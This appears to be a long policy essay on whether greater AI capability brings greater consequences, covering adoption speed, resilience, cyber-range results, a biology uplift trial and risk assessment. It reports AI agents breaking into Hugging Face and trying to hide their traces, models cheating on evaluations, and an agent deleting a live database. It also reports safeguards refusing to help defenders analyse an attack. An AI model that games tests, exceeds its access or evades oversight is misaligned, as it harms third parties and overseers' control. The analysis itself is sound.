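Proponents of this view also argue that adoption is slow in safety-critical work because complicated models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, a company that makes hospital records software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already suspected. After a failure like that, a sensible hospital asks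 for more evidence before it buys the next tool. Driverless cars developed slowly for a similar reason. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars had to learn on real roads for more than two decades, and safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last.

Slow adoption gives even a slow regulator time to act. Suppose a new kind of agent spreads through a country's hospitals at a steady rate over ten years, and the health ministry needs three years to write a rule. Three in ten hospitals will have the agent when the rule is ready. If adoption takes two years instead, every hospital will have had the agent for at least a year by then. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced it. They write that they had seen no such case in consequential work, and that the adoption rate is therefore worth watching.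 They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the advocates of automatic limits that some jobs require reactions faster than a person's, but they think such jobs are rare. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated tools handle the fast tasks while people control the reactor as a whole.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that their policies may be right but objects to the reasoning. It argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because something quite new could also spread gradually. This seems correct. The history of electricity helps us guess how long offices and hospitals will take to reorganise, but it is poor evidence about what AI agents will do once they are working there.

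### Safety depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power over their surroundings, and systems with enough power escape human control. They think many safety researchers have given up on preventing the first step and focus on making powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from becoming power, which an organisation can do by limiting a system's access.

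They make a similar argument about misuse, with the example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into giving up a password. The fraudster might ask a model to summarise an employee's public profile and write her a friendly, persuasive email. Neither task is malicious, and a model asked for the email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how the fraudster combines the steps. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people, so the main defences belong downstream of the model, in mail filters, browser warnings, access controls and staff training.

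This works well for requests that look the same whether or not they are harmful, but less well for those with few innocent uses, such as detailed help in making a weapon, which a model can refuse with little loss to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that training models to refuse makes misuse harder for casual attackers.

These defences cost money, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets often reward safety once regulators make companies bear the cost of accidents. Among developers of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence to operate and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample. People can trace a crash to the car that caused it, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected society, and regulators have been slow to act. A hospital agent could cause harm that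 is easy to trace or harm that is hard to trace. The audit log would show who deleted an allergy note, but no log would record that the doctors were gradually getting worse at diagnosis.

### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked out much of the theory behind this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people mostly discover what is dangerous by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He opposed what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until they have shown it is safe. Such a rule prevents some accidents, but it also keeps people from learning things that would have made them safer and leaves the old dangers in place. If a hospital bans its agent until someone proves it harmless, the duplicate files remain, and those can hurt patients too.

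Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. If a predicted danger never arrives, much of the money spent preventing it is wasted, whereas knowledge, wealth and spare capacity help against almost any danger. He still favoured anticipation for dangers that people can predict with confidence and know how to prevent.

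The internet provided an example in the year his book appeared. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) recounts that it infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time, and that some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Nobody had time to govern the worm while it spread, and the community set up a dedicated emergency response team only afterwards. That delay was tolerable because few businesses and almost no households were online. Azhar thinks AI agents that can search for weaknesses and adapt to what they find are a harder problem.

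Amodei cites David Collingridge's dilemma in favour of waiting until the risks were clear, but in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) Collingridge was just as worried about the dangers of waiting. By the time people know what harm a technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. To show how little people can foresee of a technology's effects, he recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

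His main advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct, rather than to forecast better. A mistake in such a decision comes to light quickly, does little harm while it lasts and is easy to undo. For the hospital, this might mean keeping a few clerks who can still merge files by hand and signing a contract that lets it remove the agent within a month. If it dismisses every clerk and rebuilds its systems around the agent, it may discover a serious fault and still be unable to do without the agent. Slow adoption makes the dilemma less severe, because faults come to light while most hospitals can still refuse the agent.

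### Resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor take their policy categories from Gary Marchant, who described the pacing problem, and his co-author Stevens. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, while liability and resilience apply afterward, although people have to build resilience beforehand. Marchant and Stevens define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm by absorbing a shock while keeping its essential functions. A hospital is resilient in this sense if it can run for a week on printed records when its computers fail for any reason.

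They reject nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls and bans on releasing models openly. They think it is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also think it is brittle. If thousands of organisations depend on one of three permitted models, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

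A third objection is that restrictions disarm defenders. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence for this. According to West Virginia University (2026), American frontier models refused to help the company analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the malicious code in its logs as an attempt to write an attack. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. So a crude restriction can hurt the victim of an attack. Giving fuller access only to defenders with verified identities might avoid this problem.

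Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no reliable model. They therefore prefer policies that help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. This argument and these policies are some of the strongest material in the essay, and people who want to slow AI development could accept nearly all of it.

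The agreement does not extend to open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting them would make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone ever built one, and recommend proceeding cautiously while staying ready to change course. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. By Collingridge's standard, open release is among the least correctable decisions in AI policy, so it is hard to reconcile with a strategy of learning from mistakes.

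### Adapting to a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea more precise by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. It compares adaptation to building sea walls, which reduces the harm from climate change without cutting the emissions that cause it.

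They trace harm through five stages, which are development, diffusion, use, initial harm and eventual impact. Restrictions on models work on the first two. Adaptation works on the other three, and has a name at each:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. A hospital could keep its staff directory off the public internet.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The hospital could train staff to recognise phishing and require a second person's approval for sensitive access.
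- Remedy reduces the damage after an attempt has succeeded. Tested backups would do this, and so would false documents planted to mislead a thief.

Suppose fraudsters using a particular model make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of hospitals, 5% succeed, and each success costs €200,000:

1,000 × 0.05 × €200,000 = €10 million

Avoidance then cuts the attempts to 800, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the cost of each success:

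800 × 0.025 × €100,000 = €2 million

The loss has fallen by four-fifths, although the model is as capable and as widely available as before. If "consequence" in the formula "capability times consequence" means total damage, the whole reduction is in that factor. If it means the damage from one successful attack, only remedy reduces it.

This scheme classifies punishment as avoidance, even though courts impose it after the harm, because the threat of punishment discourages the next attempt. Liability can therefore prevent harm, at least among people who expect to be caught and have something to lose.

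Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation to complement limits on models, and they expect those limits to weaken. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As training costs fall, a rule aimed at everyone who can train a model of a given ability must cover more people every year, eventually perhaps including private citizens.

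However, a model that doubled attempts, success rate and the amount taken per success would again multiply the loss by eight, to €16 million, which is more than the hospitals were losing before they did anything. They would need another round of improvements before such a model reached the fraudsters, although they wouldn't need to react at machine speed.

### Misuse first

In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal published "p(Doom) Is Stupid", whose title refers to estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its two writers have spent their careers separating what they consider the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than either alarmed or dismissive people suppose. They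 would prioritize what governments, criminals and terrorists might do with AI over what AI might do by itself.

They take the summer's incidents seriously. On their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment. They compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find out where it breaks. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October editorial in The Korea Times, similarly blames flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices could address. It still calls for Congress to pass laws that make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and clarify who is liable for harm to outsiders.

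The comparison with test flights is limited, because a crash can destroy other people's property as well as reveal a design flaw. The Breakthrough essay also claims that every high-profile incident involved models in training or under test. But a year earlier, an agent had deleted a company's live database on a commercial coding platform, and users have reported hundreds of cases of damaged files. These harms were much smaller, but they happened in ordinary use.

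The essay claims that misalignment is an incoherent idea, because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys (by helping to make a bioweapon) and when it disobeys (by hacking a website to find an answer). People do use the word loosely, but the two failures are easy to tell apart, because the first comes from the user's purpose and the second from the system's own propensity. The essay is more convincing when it objects to making extinction the test of what matters. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

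### Second thoughts after the summer

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject on 14 September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, as opposed to deploying them widely. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

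The first admission matters most because the original argument depended on slow adoption. If a model can do damage before anyone has bought it, slow adoption does not protect against that damage.

They think other parts of the theory held up. They had predicted that dangerous behaviour would become visible before it became disastrous, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The public still reacted fiercely. They also think the attack would have been prevented by known AI control methods, which are security measures designed for agents that may misbehave. They say these methods need more research, usable tools and organisations that apply them, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

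"AI as Normal Technology" is "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough. This is closer to the view that governance must keep pace than the paper's title suggests. The remaining disagreement is largely about method. The paper would set the pace through liability and standards for how companies organise themselves, and it regards extra spending on control as more useful than extra spending on alignment.

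Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* contains what may be the best argument against relying on resilience, that societies don't pay for it. In 2019 a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward relief and ignore preparation. They consider the situation even worse in cybersecurity, because hardly anyone in the field models catastrophes, although cascading failures could take down most of the internet for a long time.

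Wildavsky's theory requires people to learn from the disasters they survive, but COVID suggests that they may learn little. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". How much this improves safety will depend on whether the money reaches hospitals and water companies or mostly pays for research about them.

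### Errors that people survive

Wildavsky's critics had a more basic objection, which the philosopher Robert Goodin had already made about nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if there is good reason to expect small errors and people can recognise and correct them at once. Wildavsky replied that no one can be sure in advance that these conditions will hold, and that refusing to act also harms people.

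How much the objection matters depends on the share of accidents that nobody can recover from. Imagine that people need twenty serious accidents to learn how to run agents safely. If one accident in 1,000 is unrecoverable, the chance of meeting at least one along the way is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

If the share is one in fifty, the chance is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

A 2% chance of an unrecoverable accident might be tolerable if the accident would ruin one company, but it would be reckless if a civilisation were at stake. The figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but it shows why two people can agree about the value of learning from trials and disagree completely about whether to allow them. A hospital can keep accidents recoverable by running trials first on a copy of its records, then in one ward, then in several.

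Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that people will keep learning the lessons in time. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she writes that future swarms of agents could hide their traces better and companies could paper over the problem, so there may be no other warning as clear as this one. Kapoor and Narayanan take the same clumsy traces as evidence that problems become visible early. The known incidents can't settle this disagreement, because they wouldn't include an agent that hid its traces well.

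### Agents that nobody adopted

Hugging Face had not bought, installed or approved the agents that broke into it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Electricity also spread slowly, but unlike dynamos, AI agents can break into organizations that have not adopted them.

Caution about adopting AI protects a hospital from its own agent, but much less from other people's agents. A hospital could refuse all AI for twenty years and still be exposed to them through an old login page. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that nobody had specifically authorised the actions models took against real systems in three incidents.

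Defenders of the slow view can answer that the fault lay with a handful of companies, which are easier to supervise than every hospital in the world. Inspectors could require them to isolate their tests, and courts could make them pay when the isolation fails. That is a good answer for now, but it means controlling development before harm occurs, which the 2025 essay's approach was mostly meant to avoid. It also becomes harder to apply as training gets cheaper and the number of companies grows.

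### Attackers have no approval process

A hospital hesitates over a tool that is right 95% of the time, because the other 5% are patients. An extortion gang can happily use one that is wrong 95% of the time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the rest, a gang that tries 100 hospitals can expect to get into five, and the chance that it gets into at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

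The gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably hardly slows criminals, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it slows adoption. The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* describes a campaign, found by India's computer emergency team, in which criminals used publicly available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money. The tools cut the time between breaking in and doing the damage from days to a few hours. A security team that needed a day to respond, which was fast enough against the older methods, would have been too late.

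Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and have the advantage that they can search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone attacks. Google, for example, has used language models to improve its automated tests for flaws in open-source software. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought such tools generally favoured the defence. By September 2026 they considered it plausible that more capable agents would change this, and called for urgent action to help defenders.

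Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. A hospital may have to test a software update against dozens of medical devices, then wait for a night when it can take the records offline to install it. The caution that keeps an unproven sepsis tool off the ward can also delay better security defences by months, so this view requires that the same hospital adopt AI slowly for patient care and quickly for security.

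## Whether greater capability brings greater consequences

The risk a new model adds for a hospital depends on how much of the model's extra ability can reach it. Most serious harms require more than skill, which may include a way into the network, a security team that isn't looking, trained hands in a laboratory, or a manager who gives an agent write access. A more capable model changes little when these are scarce, but consequences follow capability closely when they are easy to obtain or the model can supply them. The evidence differs a great deal between hacking, biology and everyday office work.

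### Thirty-two steps

A cyber range is a simulated network that can be attacked safely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has one called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from a first look around to control of the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

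A long attack succeeds only if every step does. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't retry, its chance of completing all 32 is p^32:

0.90^32 ≈ 3%

0.99^32 ≈ 72%

In a task with many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a tool that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but this effect helps explain how consequences can jump while skill improves steadily.

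AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11.

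AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the fictional company's research computers. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, so the models had to study the network's protocols, test guesses about its weaknesses and write or repair their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours.

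The price matters as much as the success rate. An attacker who could get such a model without its safeguards could try to breach a hundred networks for $16,800. If only two were breached, each breach would cost $8,400, which is small compared with many ransoms.

### How a range differs from a defended network

Neither range contains anyone trying to stop the attack.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended company |
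|---|---|---|---|
| **Route in** | Designers planted one | Designers planted none | Attacker must find one, if it exists |
| **Protective software** | Little or none | Endpoint protection, single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic | Similar, usually with cloud security services |
| **Response to an alarm** | None | Automatic only | Staff investigate and can isolate machines |
| **Starting point** | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended | Outside |

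The last row of the table comes from a router misconfiguration that let the models in Zero Energy pose as machines inside the network, though they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and lacked security updates from recent months.

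Not all of these differences make the range easier to attack than a real network. Real companies have forgotten servers and careless staff, and Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

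The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner might improve their results. It describes the danger to a particular company less well, because the test had no defenders, and a company's defenders could lower the success rate by an amount nobody has measured.

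*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, up from 85%. An attacker also needs evasion, the skill that matters most when somebody is watching, and that score hardly changed, rising from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but hadn't succeeded against fully hardened targets.

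The UK government wrote in June that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. The cyberattacks and escapes of 2026 supply some of the missing real-world evidence, but an incident can show only that an attack can work. It doesn't show how often attacks fail.

### A doubling time that wouldn't hold still

AISI also measures how long a cyber task a model can complete on its own, using METR's approach of comparing models with the time skilled people take. It looks for the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and then, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. (The 4.2-month figure that AISI also gives is for METR's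 software tasks.)

Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 means that the tasks models can complete become 5.9 times as long over a year, rather than 2.8 times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, that would have reached roughly 40 minutes by the following April. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours.

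Six tasks support only limited conclusions. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its full set of tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable, but those results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success has to be checked before it is counted as skill.

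Damage also depends on how many attacks people attempt, and developers can limit those attempts while they control the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws and found two previously unknown flaws during it. Those results came from a special access programme, not the version most customers get. The ordinary version is less dangerous, although the underlying model is equally capable.

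That control weakens when others release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In July AISI found that the gap in cyber capability between open models and the best closed ones had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, access limits can hold back the consequences of this capability for about a year, perhaps less.

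### Novices at the bench

Biology differs because a model can explain a laboratory procedure, but a person still has to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

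It is tempting to conclude that AI made no difference, but the numbers are too small for that. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A standard approximation gives

Ratio of success rates = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8

The result is consistent with AI help either cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

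The researchers got somewhat more out of the data by pooling the separate tasks instead of counting only people who finished all of them. This analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but it's still possible that there is no benefit or a large one. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to trust it a little less.

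The trial is strong evidence that models with very high scores on written biology tests in mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. Most participants in both groups failed, presumably because they lacked practical skill, which takes longer to learn than facts and which the models couldn't supply.

The trial is limited evidence about 2026 models, which are better at spotting a mistake in a photograph of an experiment or planning around a failed step. It also doesn't cover people who already have the practical skill and lack only specialised advice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Since such trials take months to run and longer to write up, the evidence on biology will probably always come from models that companies have already replaced.

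### What people let agents do

In ordinary use, permission is the main barrier between capability and consequence. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, an increase of about a fifth. If the length of tasks that agents can do doubled every four months, it would quadruple in eight months.

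The comparison only loosely supports the argument from slow adoption. A firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts the same in the survey as one that gives an agent control of its payroll. The number of firms using AI could stay the same while the consequences of a mistake grew, because existing users connected their agents to more systems.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how customers used its models as agents. Only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from outside developers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of all agent activity was software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version.

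The 0.8% is reassuring about a typical action, less so about a large deployment. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would take

1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000

irreversible ones. Most would be harmless, like a polite reply to a customer. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own model classifying what it could see of each action, and a model can't always tell whether a person is really checking or whether a deletion has a backup behind it.

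The same study found that people gave agents more freedom as they gained experience using them. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The typical length of the agent's longest stretches of unbroken work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across new model releases, which suggests that growing trust explains much of the increase.

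This both supports and weakens the view that limiting access can contain capability. Users do hold agents back, letting them work unaided for less time than they could. But users relax these limits gradually, for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone has shown that doing so is safe. A hospital that begins with read-only access may well grant write access two years later because nothing has gone wrong.

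### What 272 experts expect

Researchers can't count harms that haven't happened, so they ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

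Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the average chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The chance was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

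The definition of catastrophe covers harms of very different severity. A loss of $100 billion spread over the world economy is a bad year for insurers, while a million deaths would be among the worst events since the Second World War. A 21% chance of catastrophe is therefore not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The study doesn't break down each estimate into money, deaths and damage to institutions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

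Nor can anyone add the estimates up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If they all had the same cause, it would be 10%. The experts weren't asked which is closer to the truth, and the researchers warn against inferring that some catastrophe is likely.

Asked to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments, the experts lowered their estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, and for weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to about 12%. They seem to believe that such efforts can remove nearly half the risk but not the rest. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. But the question didn't specify the precautions. One expert may have imagined better hospital backups and another may have imagined limits on the models themselves, so we can't tell from the answers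 whether capability has to be limited.

Expert estimates like these can show what informed people fear, which risks they rank close together, and where they disagree, but they can't establish how often events that have never occurred will happen. The experts had no record of accurate forecasts. Some had nominated themselves, and people who study a danger for a living may overrate it, so the estimates might be too high. In past forecasting tournaments, participants put comparable risks by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although their definition of catastrophe required hundreds of millions of deaths and so should give far lower figures. The panel also finished before Mythos Preview or Astra existed, so its estimates might instead be too low.

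MIT, which published the study's summary, points out that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion would hold even if the panel had overestimated the danger from weapons and cyberattacks tenfold, because the chance would still be about 2%, which no aviation regulator would accept for a comparable disaster. But the figures are too imprecise for choosing between two policies whose effects differ by a few percentage points.

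### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for harm

Regulators and companies have to act on this evidence. Testers can check whether a model meets a capability threshold by running it on a cyber range, but the threshold is a proxy for a harm that nobody has measured, and the cyber results show that the two can be only loosely connected. Two models with identical scores on Zero Energy would pose very different risks if one were free to download and the other refused attack requests and reported them.

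A risk threshold avoids that problem. A health ministry might require that the chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting a given hospital for a week stay below 1% a year. Safeguards help a developer meet such a limit, so the developer has a reason to build them, whereas a pure capability threshold applies equally to well-protected and poorly protected models. But it is hard to show that the chance is 0.9% and not 3%.

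In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would set risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. The compromise is sensible provided that companies do the second step. If nobody calculates how a capability leads to a given amount of harm, the capability threshold is just a guess, even if companies test their models against it.

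### Working out a risk step by step

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for that middle step. They describe how an accident could unfold, estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. The nuclear industry adopted the method after the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a version for AI in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, and sort likelihood and severity into broad bands, recording their evidence.

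Suppose criminals try to get into a hospital's network 20 times a year and succeed one time in ten. Once inside, their old tools take over the network 5% of the time. The security team fails to stop a takeover 30% of the time, and in 20% of those cases the backups fail too and the hospital closes for a week. The expected number of closures a year is

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006

or one in about 167 years. Now give the criminals a model as good at taking over networks as Astra was in the range, so that the third figure rises from 5% to 95%:

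20 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.114

That is one closure in about nine years. Greater capability has brought greater consequences, nineteen times greater, with no change in anything else.

The chance of success at the takeover step can't rise much above 95%, so an even stronger model would add little risk unless it also helped criminals to get in, hide from the security team or destroy the backups. The hospital can reduce the risk at the steps it controls. If better monitoring cut the security team's failure rate from 30% to 10%, and testing cut the backups' failure rate from 20% to 5%, closures would fall to 0.0095 a year, or one in about 105 years. The hospital would need these large improvements just to be nearly as safe as it was before the model appeared.

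A ministry with a limit of 1% a year would just barely approve that hospital. But only the takeover figure comes from anything like a measurement, and even that was made on a test range with no defenders. If each of the other four figures could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the result could easily be off by a factor of nine (3 to the power √4). The true risk might be one closure in 12 years or one in 950. If all four errors ran in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 81.

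In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the Reactor Safety Study, an assessment of nuclear power plants, had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The method remained in use because it was good at finding weak points, such as small leaks and operators' mistakes, even when its totals were doubtful. It is probably most useful for AI in the same way. The hospital can use the calculation to see that backups deserve money this year without trusting the figure of one in 105.

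AI is a harder case than a reactor, though. Unlike a reactor valve, an AI system may find another way to fail after engineers strengthen it, and its developers may replace it every four months with one that behaves differently.

### Choosing uses by their consequences

Another approach is to sort uses by what would happen if the system went wrong and put the strictest controls on the worst, without estimating how likely failure is. A hospital could allow any agent, however capable, to draft letters and book rooms, require a pharmacist to approve dose changes, and ban agents from controlling ventilators.

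Reserving human review for irreversible actions requires no forecast of what next year's model will be able to do. That is a great advantage when a test range built to last can be beaten on first use. It also focuses human attention. If a company with a million agent actions a day sent only the irreversible 0.8% to people, 40 reviewers handling 200 each could look at all of them. Someone would still have to sort the actions correctly, and a reversible step can lead to a disaster, as when an agent quietly changes a setting that a pump will use tomorrow.

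The approach works for harms from a use somebody chose. It does little against criminals, who don't register their uses, or against an agent that leaves its task and accesses systems its owner never meant it to touch. In those cases the model's capability matters again, because no one gets to choose the setting.

### What companies and laws do now

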